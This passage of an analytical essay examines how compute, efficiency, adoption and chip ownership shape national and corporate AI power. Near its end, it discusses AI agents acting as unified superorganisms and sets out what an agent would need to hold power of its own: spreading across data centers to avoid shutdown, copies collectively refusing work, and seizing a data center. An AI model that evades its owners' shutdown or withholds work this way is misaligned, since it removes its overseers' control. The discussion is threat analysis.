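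The paper places "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity and ordinary elsewhere, between the gradual and abrupt cases. The loss from falling behind in this kind of AI would depend on whether a rival's survival rested on those areas.

Pruet and colleagues use military planning to illustrate an abrupt gain. A commander may set a trap, a move that looks attractive to the enemy but turns out badly several decisions later. A planner that looks 10 decisions ahead will walk into a trap that closes after 12, while one that looks 13 ahead will avoid it. If a planner considered every possible sequence, with three options at each decision, ten times the compute would let it look about two decisions further ahead (the logarithm of 10 to base 3). With ten options, it would look one decision further. That gain might make no difference in most campaigns but matter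 a great deal in one where it lets the planner foresee a trap. Actual planning systems discard most options early, so they could gain more decisions of foresight, but the value of each would still be uneven.

### National power in zettaFLOPS

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models a state's power from AI agents as directly dependent on its compute. Clancy works at a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security, and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects and does not yet include a simulation. Its main unit is the zettaFLOPS (10^21 FLOP per second).

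The model divides a state's compute between training and inference. Clancy and Naugle compare training to designing a new military aircraft and inference to flying the ones already built. Their supplement, *AI Sovereignty and National Power*, puts training's current share of capacity at nearly 70 percent. It assumes that chips run 40 percent of the time for inference and 80 percent for training, and that slow memory reduces the compute delivered to about 10 percent of what remains.

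These assumptions remove most of a state's rated compute. The supplement rates an H100 at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about twice the figure that Epoch AI uses, so a state with a million of them would have 4 zettaFLOPS. Thirty percent of that, or 1.2 zettaFLOPS, would go to inference. Running the chips 40 percent of the time reduces this to 0.48, and the memory limit reduces it to 0.048, slightly more than 1 percent of the original. (The supplement's example leaves out the last step and gives 0.4, but applying its 10 percent factor gives 0.04.) If the state stopped training and ran models on all its chips, its inference compute would more than triple without new chips, but it would never build a better model. An index of total compute would not reflect the shift to inference or the loss of training.

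Besides compute, Clancy and Naugle count how many leading models a state has in the newest generation, in the last three generations and in all of them. They separate the generations by analogy with aircraft, since a few of the latest can defeat a larger number of old ones. A separate ratio measures the share of a state's compute that the state itself controls. They call all these measures notional, and they chose the number of models in a generation arbitrarily.

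The diagram also shows how a rival can reduce a state's compute by cutting off its supply of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers, or by attacking its data centers. On March 1, 2026, Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may pay more attention to such sites as they multiply.

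There are few large data centers. The supplement lists eleven, ten American and one Chinese, which together hold about 3 million H100e, more than a sixth of Stanford HAI's total for the world. Striking eleven places could not destroy a sixth of the world's people or steel mills. This concentration raises *q*, the chance that a first strike would work, and makes compute a more fragile kind of latent power than population.

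### An addition to older kinds of power, or a cause of them

Several think tanks compare compute with older strategic materials. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* likens it to oil and steel-making capacity because it is scarce, controllable, concentrated in few hands, and useful to both the economy and the armed forces. Controlling oil gave the Allies a major advantage over Germany and Japan in the Second World War, and a handful of companies now dominate the supply of advanced chips more completely than anyone dominated oil then. Egan argues that the country with the strongest compute will be better able to train the best models, run them at scale and experiment with new methods, and that each advantage will strengthen the others. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power and urge democracies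 to pull ahead while they can.

One objection is that scarcity makes people inventive. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued that American export controls had pushed Chinese developers toward efficient methods, which would help them even more once China made its own advanced chips. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would tax imports of AI chips and companies would sell theirs, but both are buying as many as they can. This is a convincing argument that compute is valuable, but it does not show how much compute is worth compared with a larger army or economy, which we would need to know to rank states by power.

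*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) offers a different way to argue for this view. Power transition theory holds that war between great powers is most likely when a rising challenger draws level with the leading state. It derives a state's power from its population, its economy and its government's political capacity. The preprint treats AI as changing all three, and thus how fast the challenger catches up.

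If that is right, compute should not be a separate component of an index. Its effects would appear in output, energy use and weapons, and a separate entry for chips would count them twice. *The Global Transition* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) models one such effect. It projects that the United States will have 25.3 percent of world output in 2100 and China 16.9 percent if automation raises capital's share of income through 2050 ten times faster than it has recently. A measure of wealth would record that outcome without data on compute. Compute might still be worth tracking as an early sign, since a country buys its chips before its economy grows from using them.

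### Compute indices already in use

The bank Morgan Stanley has proposed a measure called "Gross Domestic Intelligence". The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI* describes it as measuring who has the most AI resources, especially GPUs, networking equipment and data centers, and Moneywise adds specialized intellectual capital. Morgan Stanley's analysts suggest that investors may use it to judge the competitiveness of nations and industries. Their claim is about economic returns, so we can't infer from it who would win a war.

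The market-research firm IDC, the Chinese server maker Inspur and Tsinghua University publish a Global Computing Index. It scores countries on their computing capacity, how efficiently they use it, how widely they apply it and the infrastructure that supports it. The 2021–2022 edition gave the United States 77 points and China 70, and associated each extra point with a rise of about 0.18 percent in gross domestic product. The association does not show that servers made countries rich, because rich countries can afford more servers. Inspur also has an interest in the conclusion that servers increase wealth, since it sells them.

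China scores nine tenths as high as the United States on that index, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only roughly a seventh as much AI compute. The Chinese index includes ordinary servers and rewards wide use, whereas Epoch AI estimates where AI chips ended up, largely from customs records. China's share in the Epoch AI data also depends on whether chips are counted by number or by performance. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data, gives China about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of their performance, because it depends more on weaker chips.

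TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks countries by the total capacity of their AI clusters and lists the United States at 39.7 million H100e. That is more than twice Stanford HAI's figure for the whole world, so the ranking must include unfinished sites. A similar list from Voronoi puts the United Arab Emirates second with 23 million H100e and lists China at only 400,000, whereas Epoch AI's estimates imply about 2 million.

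China's total compute is hard to establish. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. Across that range, China's share of world compute would be about 10 to 17 percent. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in an earlier Epoch AI dataset as lower bounds. The location of AI supercomputers is also an imperfect guide to who uses them, since customers abroad can use many of them through the cloud (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

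### Adding compute to the CINC

Putting compute into the CINC shows how much a ranking can owe to its design. If compute receives a weight *w* and the six original components share the rest, a state's new score is

$$S=(1-w)\times\text{CINC}+w\times\text{compute share}$$

In the version of the data that ends in 2012, China scores about 0.22 and the United States about 0.14. At the time, China made about 46 percent of the world's steel and the United States about 6 percent. The results below combine these older scores with Epoch AI's compute shares of 10 percent for China and 72 percent for the United States. They illustrate the method and are not a current ranking.

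| Version of the index | China | United States | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six components | 0.220 | 0.140 | China, 0.080 |
| Compute added with 5 percent of the weight | 0.214 | 0.169 | China, 0.045 |
| Compute added with one seventh of the weight | 0.203 | 0.223 | United States, 0.020 |
| Compute added with half the weight | 0.160 | 0.430 | United States, 0.270 |
| Steel removed and nothing added | 0.172 | 0.156 | China, 0.016 |
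| Steel replaced by compute | 0.160 | 0.250 | United States, 0.090 |

The United States overtakes China when compute has about 11 percent of the weight. At equal weights, where compute has one seventh (14 percent), the United States leads by only 0.02, or by 0.01 if smuggling has raised China's share of compute to 17 percent. Newer data could easily change the order, because at equal weights the United States comes first only if China's lead on the original index is smaller than about 0.10.

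Replacing steel with compute has a much larger effect, but only partly because of compute. Steel is one of China's strongest components, so removing it eliminates most of China's lead even before compute is added. There is a precedent for removing it, since Mearsheimer dropped steel after 1960, but the result would then depend a good deal on a judgment about whether steel should count.

The order below the top two changes little. Adding compute as a seventh component would lower India's score on the index from about 0.08 to about 0.07, but India would remain third. Germany, Japan and France once led in high-performance computing but had only marginal shares of AI clusters by May 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they would gain almost nothing.

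The exception comes from a poor count of compute. According to Voronoi's figures, the United Arab Emirates has more than a quarter of the world's AI compute. If compute had one seventh of the weight, that share alone would give the country a score of about 0.04, slightly more than Russia's. Russia has a nuclear arsenal and more than ten times as many people.

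## The view that the quality of each copy matters more than the number

Adding compute to the CINC treats every chip as equally useful, regardless of its owner or the model it runs. But the same chips can run many weak copies or a few strong ones. Li and Bye estimate that the AI hardware that manufacturers can produce over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

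Comparing two models from 2026 shows what an owner gives up by running more copies of a weaker model. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Kimi's developer sells close to cost. If so, the same chips could generate almost four times as many tokens with Kimi. But Kimi scored 8 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and the best score on that index rises by only about 14 points a year.

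An owner with a million routine documents to translate would probably choose Kimi, but an owner looking for a software flaw that only GPT-5.5 can find would gain nothing from running four times as many copies of Kimi. Raw compute is most misleading as a measure for tasks like finding that flaw, because the chip count is the same whichever model runs on the chips.

### Longer reasoning, fewer copies

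An owner can also improve a copy by letting it reason for longer, a method known as inference scaling. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its reasoning model o1 included a chart in which the model's score on a hard mathematics test rose with the compute it used per question. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers what happens to the number of copies if developers rely on this method.

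Suppose a model needs 100 times more compute per task to reach its best performance. The same chips can then handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once as they could with an equally able model that didn't need the extra reasoning. Amodei's millions of copies would become tens of thousands. Ord notes that one could instead describe this as the same number of copies running 100 times slower. Either way, the chips do a hundredth of the work in a day.

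The fall may be steeper still for agents, because each token takes more compute to write when the model has more earlier text to take into account. Epoch AI modeled Kimi K2.6 running on all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI compute. If each request contained 8,000 tokens of text to read and 1,000 to write, the chips could write about 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens to read, 16 times as many, they could write only 500 million a second, a 40-fold drop.

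Extra reasoning can replace some training. Ord cites evidence that ten times the inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute, which is the compute for the first and usually largest stage of training. An earlier version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

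$$\text{effective gain} = \text{gain in pre-training} + 0.7\times\text{gain in inference}$$

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform almost as well as one trained with 10^27. In practice, the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. The gains are largest on long tasks and on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, so the rule may work poorly for negotiation or military judgment.

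### When a costly model guarantees many copies

Davidson's estimate for GPT-4 rested on the opposite argument, that anyone able to train a costly model must already have enough hardware to run a great many copies of it. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6PD FLOP, and writing one token takes about 2P. If training lasts N seconds, the same hardware can afterwards write

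$$\frac{6PD/N}{2P}=\frac{3D}{N}\ \text{tokens per second}$$

A model's size doesn't affect how many tokens per second its owner can generate on the hardware used to train it. A larger model needs more compute to run, but its owner also needed proportionally more hardware to train it in the same time. Hardware that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days can run it at about 3.5 million tokens a second.

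This requires Davidson's assumptions about the hardware and a fixed number of tokens per task. Ord's argument differs on the second point. If a task needs *r* times as many tokens, the number of tasks the hardware can handle at once is proportional to D/(N*r*). The length of the training run is constant in the table.

| Developer's choice | Training text | Tokens per task | Tasks handled at once |
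|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the training compute, split by the Chinchilla rule | 10 times | Unchanged | 10 times |
| Same model, 100 times the reasoning | Unchanged | 100 times | One hundredth |
| 100 times the training compute and 10 times the reasoning | 10 times | 10 times | Unchanged |

Both arguments are therefore correct under their own assumptions. Davidson's applies when developers improve models with more parameters and more training text. Ord's applies when models improve by reasoning for longer while training stays near its present scale, perhaps because developers run short of good text.

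Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for its successes, falls between the two. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on it as on pre-training. If a developer doubles training compute this way without enlarging the model or lengthening the run, it needs twice the hardware, which can then run twice as many copies. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning works largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. If outputs become more than twice as long, the doubled hardware can handle fewer tasks than the original hardware could before.

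The two ways to improve each copy, more pre-training and longer reasoning, also suit different owners. Under Forethought's rule, matching a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would take about 27 times as much inference compute on every task. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times the parameters, so each token takes about 3.2 times as much compute. On a fixed stock of chips, an owner could run about a third as many copies after switching to the larger model, but about one twenty-seventh as many after switching to longer reasoning.

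The owner can reserve longer reasoning for the tasks that need it. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times as much compute on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple one. An actor with few chips could therefore run a handful of excellent copies, but not millions. Ord warns that this helps people who need only a few answers, such as how to obtain biological weapons. An index of total compute would rank these people near the bottom.

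### The same chips do more each year

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, a trend known as algorithmic efficiency. They train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, which is called distillation. They use a small, fast model to propose several tokens at a time for the main model to check, which Epoch AI calculates raises output on the same chips by a factor of 1.6 to 2. They also train models to reason more briefly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the total cost despite a higher price per token.

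In the latest broad measurement, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Overall, the price fell 13-fold a year. The decline slowed from 75-fold a year when a score was new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. For example, a question from a graduate-level science exam cost 30 cents to answer with OpenAI's o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

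The 13-fold figure is too high, however, for someone who already owns the chips, because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, neither of which makes an existing chip do more work. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of better methods by looking only at open models, whose sellers compete on price, and dividing out the falling cost of hardware. They found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year but algorithmic efficiency accounted for only about 3-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their more exact figure for the science exam, 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That is close to the rate for training, about 2.7-fold a year.

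| Measure | Change per year | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a given score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | Methods, hardware and profit margins |
| Price of a given score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | Methods, hardware and profit margins |
| Inference efficiency on the science exam | 3.22-fold | Methods only |
| Training efficiency | 2.7-fold | Methods only |

At 3.22-fold a year, a fixed stock of chips could run about ten times as many copies of an agent of a given ability after two years, though the true figure could be anywhere from 2.4 to 46 times. Making up for the hundredfold loss in Ord's example would take nearly four years. An owner who could also replace old chips at falling prices would recover sooner, in about two years if costs fell tenfold a year. Epoch AI therefore considers the burden of long reasoning temporary, though it cautions that distilled models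 tend to do better on tests than in other work.

Many owners also use the savings to run better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models on these tests rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The world's stock of AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, which offsets only the low end of that range. So the population of agents at last year's standard may be growing quickly while the population at the current best standard shrinks.

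A count of chips therefore becomes a poorer measure of power over time, as steel tonnage did. Steel tonnage was a worse guide to what an economy could do in 1960 than in 1860, and Mearsheimer stopped using it. On the central estimate, a million H100e supports ten times the population in 2026 that it did in 2024, at a fixed standard.

The aging would matter little if everyone's chips improved at the same rate, because each actor's share of the world total, the kind of measure the CINC uses, would not change. A compute index built on such shares becomes inaccurate only when some actors use their chips better than others.

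### Ranking two actors by efficiency-adjusted compute

The obvious correction is to multiply each actor's compute by its efficiency, the amount of work of a given standard that it gets from one unit. The political scientist Michael Beckley's net measure of state power makes a broadly similar correction to gross resources. If actor A has 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 1, while actor B has 4 units and an efficiency of 3, the corrected totals are 10 for A and 12 for B.

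| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 10 | 4 |
| Share of raw compute | 71 percent | 29 percent |
| Efficiency | 1 | 3 |
| Efficiency-adjusted compute | 10 | 12 |
| Share of adjusted compute | 45 percent | 55 percent |

A has 2.5 times as much raw compute as B, but B leads by 1.2 to 1 after adjusting for efficiency. B leads whenever it is more than 2.5 times as efficient as A.

The adjusted figure still counts only work done to one standard. B might be three times as efficient at programming and no better at translation, in which case the ranking would depend on the task. If B's copies can do something that A's cannot do with any amount of compute, no multiplier describes the advantage, and only a contest between them could show how much it matters.

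### How long an efficiency lead lasts

Defenders of compute reply that B's advantage will not last. Researchers publish their methods, rivals imitate them, and open-weight releases let anyone run the resulting models on their own chips. A can adopt B's methods within months, but B would need to buy and power six more units of hardware to match A.

At the measured rate of 3.22-fold a year, a threefold lead in efficiency is worth about 11 months of progress, and A has more adjusted units than B as long as its methods are less than about nine and a half months behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, which gives a rough idea of how far behind followers are. If A's methods were four months behind, B would be only 1.5 times as efficient and would have 5.9 adjusted units to A's 10.

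Other measurements give a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model in May, scored about the same as GPT-5 had in August 2025, roughly nine months earlier. Even with a nine-month delay, B would have 9.6 units, just short of A. But if progress were at the top of the confidence interval, 6.75-fold a year, a seven-month delay would be enough to put B ahead.

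These delays also measure efficiency imperfectly, because they compare what models can do, not how much compute they need to do it. Open models may look closer than they are if distillation helps them most on tests. But some of their abilities are clearly real. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

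Better training methods also may not help every actor equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains from these methods depend heavily on scale. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over a decade, but at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny training run by current standards, the improvement could be as little as 20-fold. If the same holds for later methods, an actor with little compute would gain less from the same published research than a larger rival, and compute would matter more than the simple multiplication suggests.

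*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) considers a user with a fixed inference budget. When the cost of inference falls tenfold, that user can run a model ten times larger, and eventually the budget covers the largest model available. In the paper's analysis, the performance gap between rich and poor actors closes much faster for inference than for training. This partly supports the defenders of compute and partly undermines them, because rich actors could still run more copies, but those copies would eventually be no better than a poor actor's.

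The difference in compute between the United States and China is larger than any likely difference in efficiency. The strongest open models are Chinese, and if Chinese methods trail by four to seven months, each American chip does 1.5 to 2 times as much work. That would widen the American lead from about 7 to 1 to between 10 and 14 to 1, but most of the lead would still come from the number of chips.

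Companies are much closer together in compute. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic in December 2025, and Anthropic could have made up the difference with a lead of just four months in inference methods. Methods take about that long to reach open models, so ranking two such companies by raw compute could easily put them in the wrong order.

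## The view that control and use of compute matter more than its amount

A chip adds to an actor's power only if the actor can direct it and has useful work for it. Some writers therefore ask how widely a country uses AI and who controls the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough in compute that a few months' lead in methods could reverse their order, and both own very few of the chips they use. Control is an even harder question for AI agents, because they usually run on someone else's machines.

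### Adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that states rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses in most industries. Ding thinks it matters more which country puts a new technology to work fastest across its whole economy than which country led in inventing it. Older accounts of rising powers focus on who led in inventing the key technologies of the day, such as textile machinery and steam engines in the first industrial revolution. In an interview with The Wire China about what this means for AI, Ding said that political leaders are focusing on the wrong things and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

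On this view, a lead in chips becomes national power only as fast as hospitals, factories and ministries learn to use AI. Pruet and colleagues compare today's use of AI to the early use of electricity in factories, when owners replaced a central source of mechanical power with an electric one. Larger gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

Many of the security experts they interviewed considered adoption the decisive factor for armed forces too. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well the forces assimilate it. He compared an army that cannot assimilate AI to a guest who can't eat at a feast because their "jaw is wired shut."

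National figures on AI use differ greatly from those on compute. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 percent in Singapore used generative AI, according to Microsoft data reported by the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The world average was 18.8 percent. The United States ranked 21st, with 33.0 percent, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

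The United States has about 220 million people of working age and the world about 5.3 billion. At these rates, about 73 million of the world's billion AI users are American. The country has about 7 percent of the users but 72 percent of the compute. Much of that compute serves people abroad, and some of it trains models or runs agents that use far more compute than a person chatting does.

A high rate of use does not make a small country powerful. The Emirates have about 9 million people of working age, so even at 73.3 percent they have fewer than a tenth as many users as the United States. The rate is also a crude measure of use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts everyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, based on data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for market share and internet access. Someone who asked a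 chatbot for one recipe therefore counts as much as an engineer who runs agents all day. The report also gives no separate figure for armed forces, to which Danzig's point applies.

Adoption is unlikely to put China ahead of the United States. China has a seventh as much compute as the United States, so it would need to get seven times as much useful work from each unit of compute to match it. If Ding is right that the United States spreads technology better, adoption would widen the American lead. Adoption could easily change the ranking of countries whose stocks of chips are closer in size.

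### Owning, hosting, using and requisitioning chips

Suppose an American cloud company owns a chip, keeps it in a data center in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. A compute index could credit that chip to any of three countries.

| Basis of the count | Who gets the credit | What that country or its company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | United States | Sell the chip or choose who rents it |
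| Hosting | Malaysia | Enter the building and cut the power |
| Use | China | Decide what work the chip does |
| Requisition | Depends on the crisis | Make the chip work for the government |

Which country the index should credit with the chip depends on what the index is meant to predict. For economic growth or research in peacetime, it should credit China, since a Chinese company chooses the work and keeps the results. If the company trains a model on the chip, it still has the model after the lease ends.

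In a confrontation between the United States and China, the user's position is much weaker. Washington could order the American company to end the lease, and the company could then assign the chip other work remotely. Malaysia could switch the chip off, which would give it bargaining power, but it might be unable to run the chip without the owner's software and passwords. An index that counted this ability to block use as compute would count the same chip more than once.

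To estimate how much compute an actor would control in a crisis, one could multiply each group of chips by the probability that the actor could still direct it. If a country had 2 million H100e at home and rented another million abroad, with only a 10 percent chance of keeping the rented chips, it would have 3 million in peacetime but an expected 2.1 million in the crisis. Even chips at home take time to requisition, a delay that Compute Mobilization Latency would measure.

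How much compute China has depends on these distinctions. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI, while about 10 percent has ended up in China. Neither figure includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, says in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that people can use AI chips remotely. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* describes Malaysia as a hub both for smuggling chips and for Chinese companies that invest legally in computing there. It warns that controls will have gaps if they track where chips are shipped but not who uses them.

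Epoch AI noted that in April 2026, US export controls still generally allowed Chinese customers to rent compute abroad, subject to limits on its use and checks against sanctions lists. In November, the US government issued a rule to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around its chip restrictions, according to BIS (2026), the agency that administers export controls. If the rule works, an index that counts chips by who uses them would have to subtract many from China's total, even though the chips would still be in the same data centers.

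Some AI companies rely on compute that other companies own. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from companies like these. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, rents capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic used about twice as much compute as SpaceX at the end of 2025, and Colossus 1 alone would raise that to almost five times as much. An index based on ownership would not change, because SpaceX would still own the data centers.

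The five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent. If about 16 million H100e were in operation, as Epoch AI estimates, then at least 8 million were doing other work, such as running smaller companies' models or selecting posts and advertisements for Instagram users. This compute is latent power in Mearsheimer's sense, because a government that could requisition it, along with a good model to run on it, could field far more agents than any of the five developers.

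Even an AI developer may not control all the copies of its own model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the hardware. Counting those chips might raise OpenAI's compute by around 25 percent. The chips add to the population of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could not simply reassign them to other work.

### One actor, many actors or a workforce

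A human population has interests of its own. Soldiers can desert and workers can strike, so a government that wants their effort has to pay, persuade or threaten them. By contrast, the owner of a data center can usually reassign the AI copies running there or switch them off.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman describes conditions in which copies of a brain emulation would act as a single unit. An emulation is a program that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman calls a group of related copies a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

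A superorganism of emulations could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards to free the hardware for the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Copies that cared about their own survival would try to escape deletion, but members of a superorganism would accept it.

Deletion would also keep the group loyal, because all copies of a saved file start with the same motives and the group could replace each copy before experience changed its motives. A state could staff its army, bureaucracy and police this way.

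Shulman then imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its losses as it built new hardware, so its *c*, the loss from attacking in the earlier condition for a first strike, would be much lower. Two populations of equal size and compute could therefore differ greatly in their willingness to fight.

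Robin Hanson, an economist who writes about emulations, doubts that copies would unite on such a scale. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that people often share values closely within teams and companies, but much less within nations. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and merging what they have learned into one mind may not be easy. A group that kept restarting from a single file would lose much of this learning. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains in coordination. For example, a copy could agree before it was made that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

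Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society in which most brain emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task, and whole teams are often copied together. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* explains that the copies of one original form a clan. Most of an emulation's companions are clan members or teammates. Such a society would have many actors, some of them very large.

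How an index should count AI agents' compute depends on whose aims the agents pursue and whether they act together. Suppose a million copies of a model run on a million H100e. If they share aims and pursue them together whatever their instructions, they are one actor with a million H100e. If each has its own aims and bargains with the others, they are a million actors with one H100e each, and their combined compute predicts little unless they form alliances. If they do what their users ask, they are a workforce, and the index should credit their compute to whoever directs them.

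Today's AI agents are mostly a workforce. Copies of the same model can work for opposing companies in a lawsuit, so identical parameters do not put them on the same side. In a 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended his argument to intelligent software in general. Whether the argument applies to AI models depends largely on whether their aims come from training, which all copies share, or from instructions, which differ between copies. A 2016 Econlib critique of Hanson's book makes a similar distinction, arguing that people would stay in charge of AI systems with robot-like minds, but perhaps not of those with human-like ones.

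### What an agent would need to hold power of its own

An agent can have latent power of its own only if it has aims that outlast its current task, because otherwise it has no use for reserve resources. It also needs compute that its opponents cannot easily take away.

AI agents could get compute by earning money and renting it. But Shulman expects that in a competitive market people would keep making copies until the wage of a copy fell to the cost of running it. If a million copies each earned $2.00 an hour and paid $1.99 for hardware, they would have only $10,000 an hour between them to spend on anything else. Like the Russian peasants in Mearsheimer's account, they would leave little wealth to mobilize, so their surplus would be a better guide to their latent power than their number.

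The owner of a data center can also shut down an agent that rents compute there. OpenAI rents compute too, but it can sue a provider that breaks a contract. An agent without legal standing would need a person or company to hold the lease for it, or would have to spread across so many data centers that no single owner could shut it down.

The agent must also be able to withhold its work. A strike puts pressure on an employer because strikers are hard to replace, but the owner of one uncooperative copy can delete it and start another within minutes. If every copy refuses, restarting doesn't help, and the owner has to retrain the model or switch to a different one. The leverage of copies that act together therefore depends on how hard it is for the owner to do either, and they have little if a rival's model can do the same work the next day.

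Agents would need people to supply electricity and replace broken chips until the agents controlled machines that could do so. An agent that seized a data center for a week might do great damage, but it would lack the resources to maintain or rebuild its computing power.

### The case for counting hardware anyway

Those who favor compute indices reply that adoption and control can change within months, while hardware takes years to build. The lease of Colossus 1 supports the claim about control, since Anthropic gained a large data center by signing a contract. Adoption has also grown quickly in South Korea, where the share of working-age people using AI rose from 30.7 percent in the second half of 2025 to 40.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft also found that the number of accepted code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub, a site for sharing software, grew 28-fold in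 ten months.

Hardware is harder to obtain, so China could change its laws or train its officers much sooner than it could close its gap with America in AI chips. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of American GDP, though they face growing constraints from the electricity grid, permitting rules and political opposition, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

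The reply is more convincing about control than about adoption. A government can order a change in who uses the chips on its territory, but it can't make an army good at using AI that way. About 66 percent of people in the Global South have internet access, compared with 90 percent in the Global North, and the gap in AI use is growing. Quick growth in chatbot use may also be weak evidence of the slow reorganization of industries that Ding has in mind.

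A buyer with money and a finished building can gain compute quickly by outbidding others for chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company, took about three months to install new chips in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. A lead in chips also shrinks unless its owner keeps buying. If the world's stock continued to grow 3.3-fold a year and the United States added nothing, the US share would fall from 72 percent to about 22 percent in one year.

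## How well indices of latent power have predicted wars and disputes

Anyone who uses compute as an index of power assumes that the side with more resources usually wins. Political scientists have tested the same assumption on two centuries of wars and disputes between states. The side with the higher score on such an index has usually won, but it has lost too often for the index to reliably predict the outcome of a single war.

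### The case against gross measures

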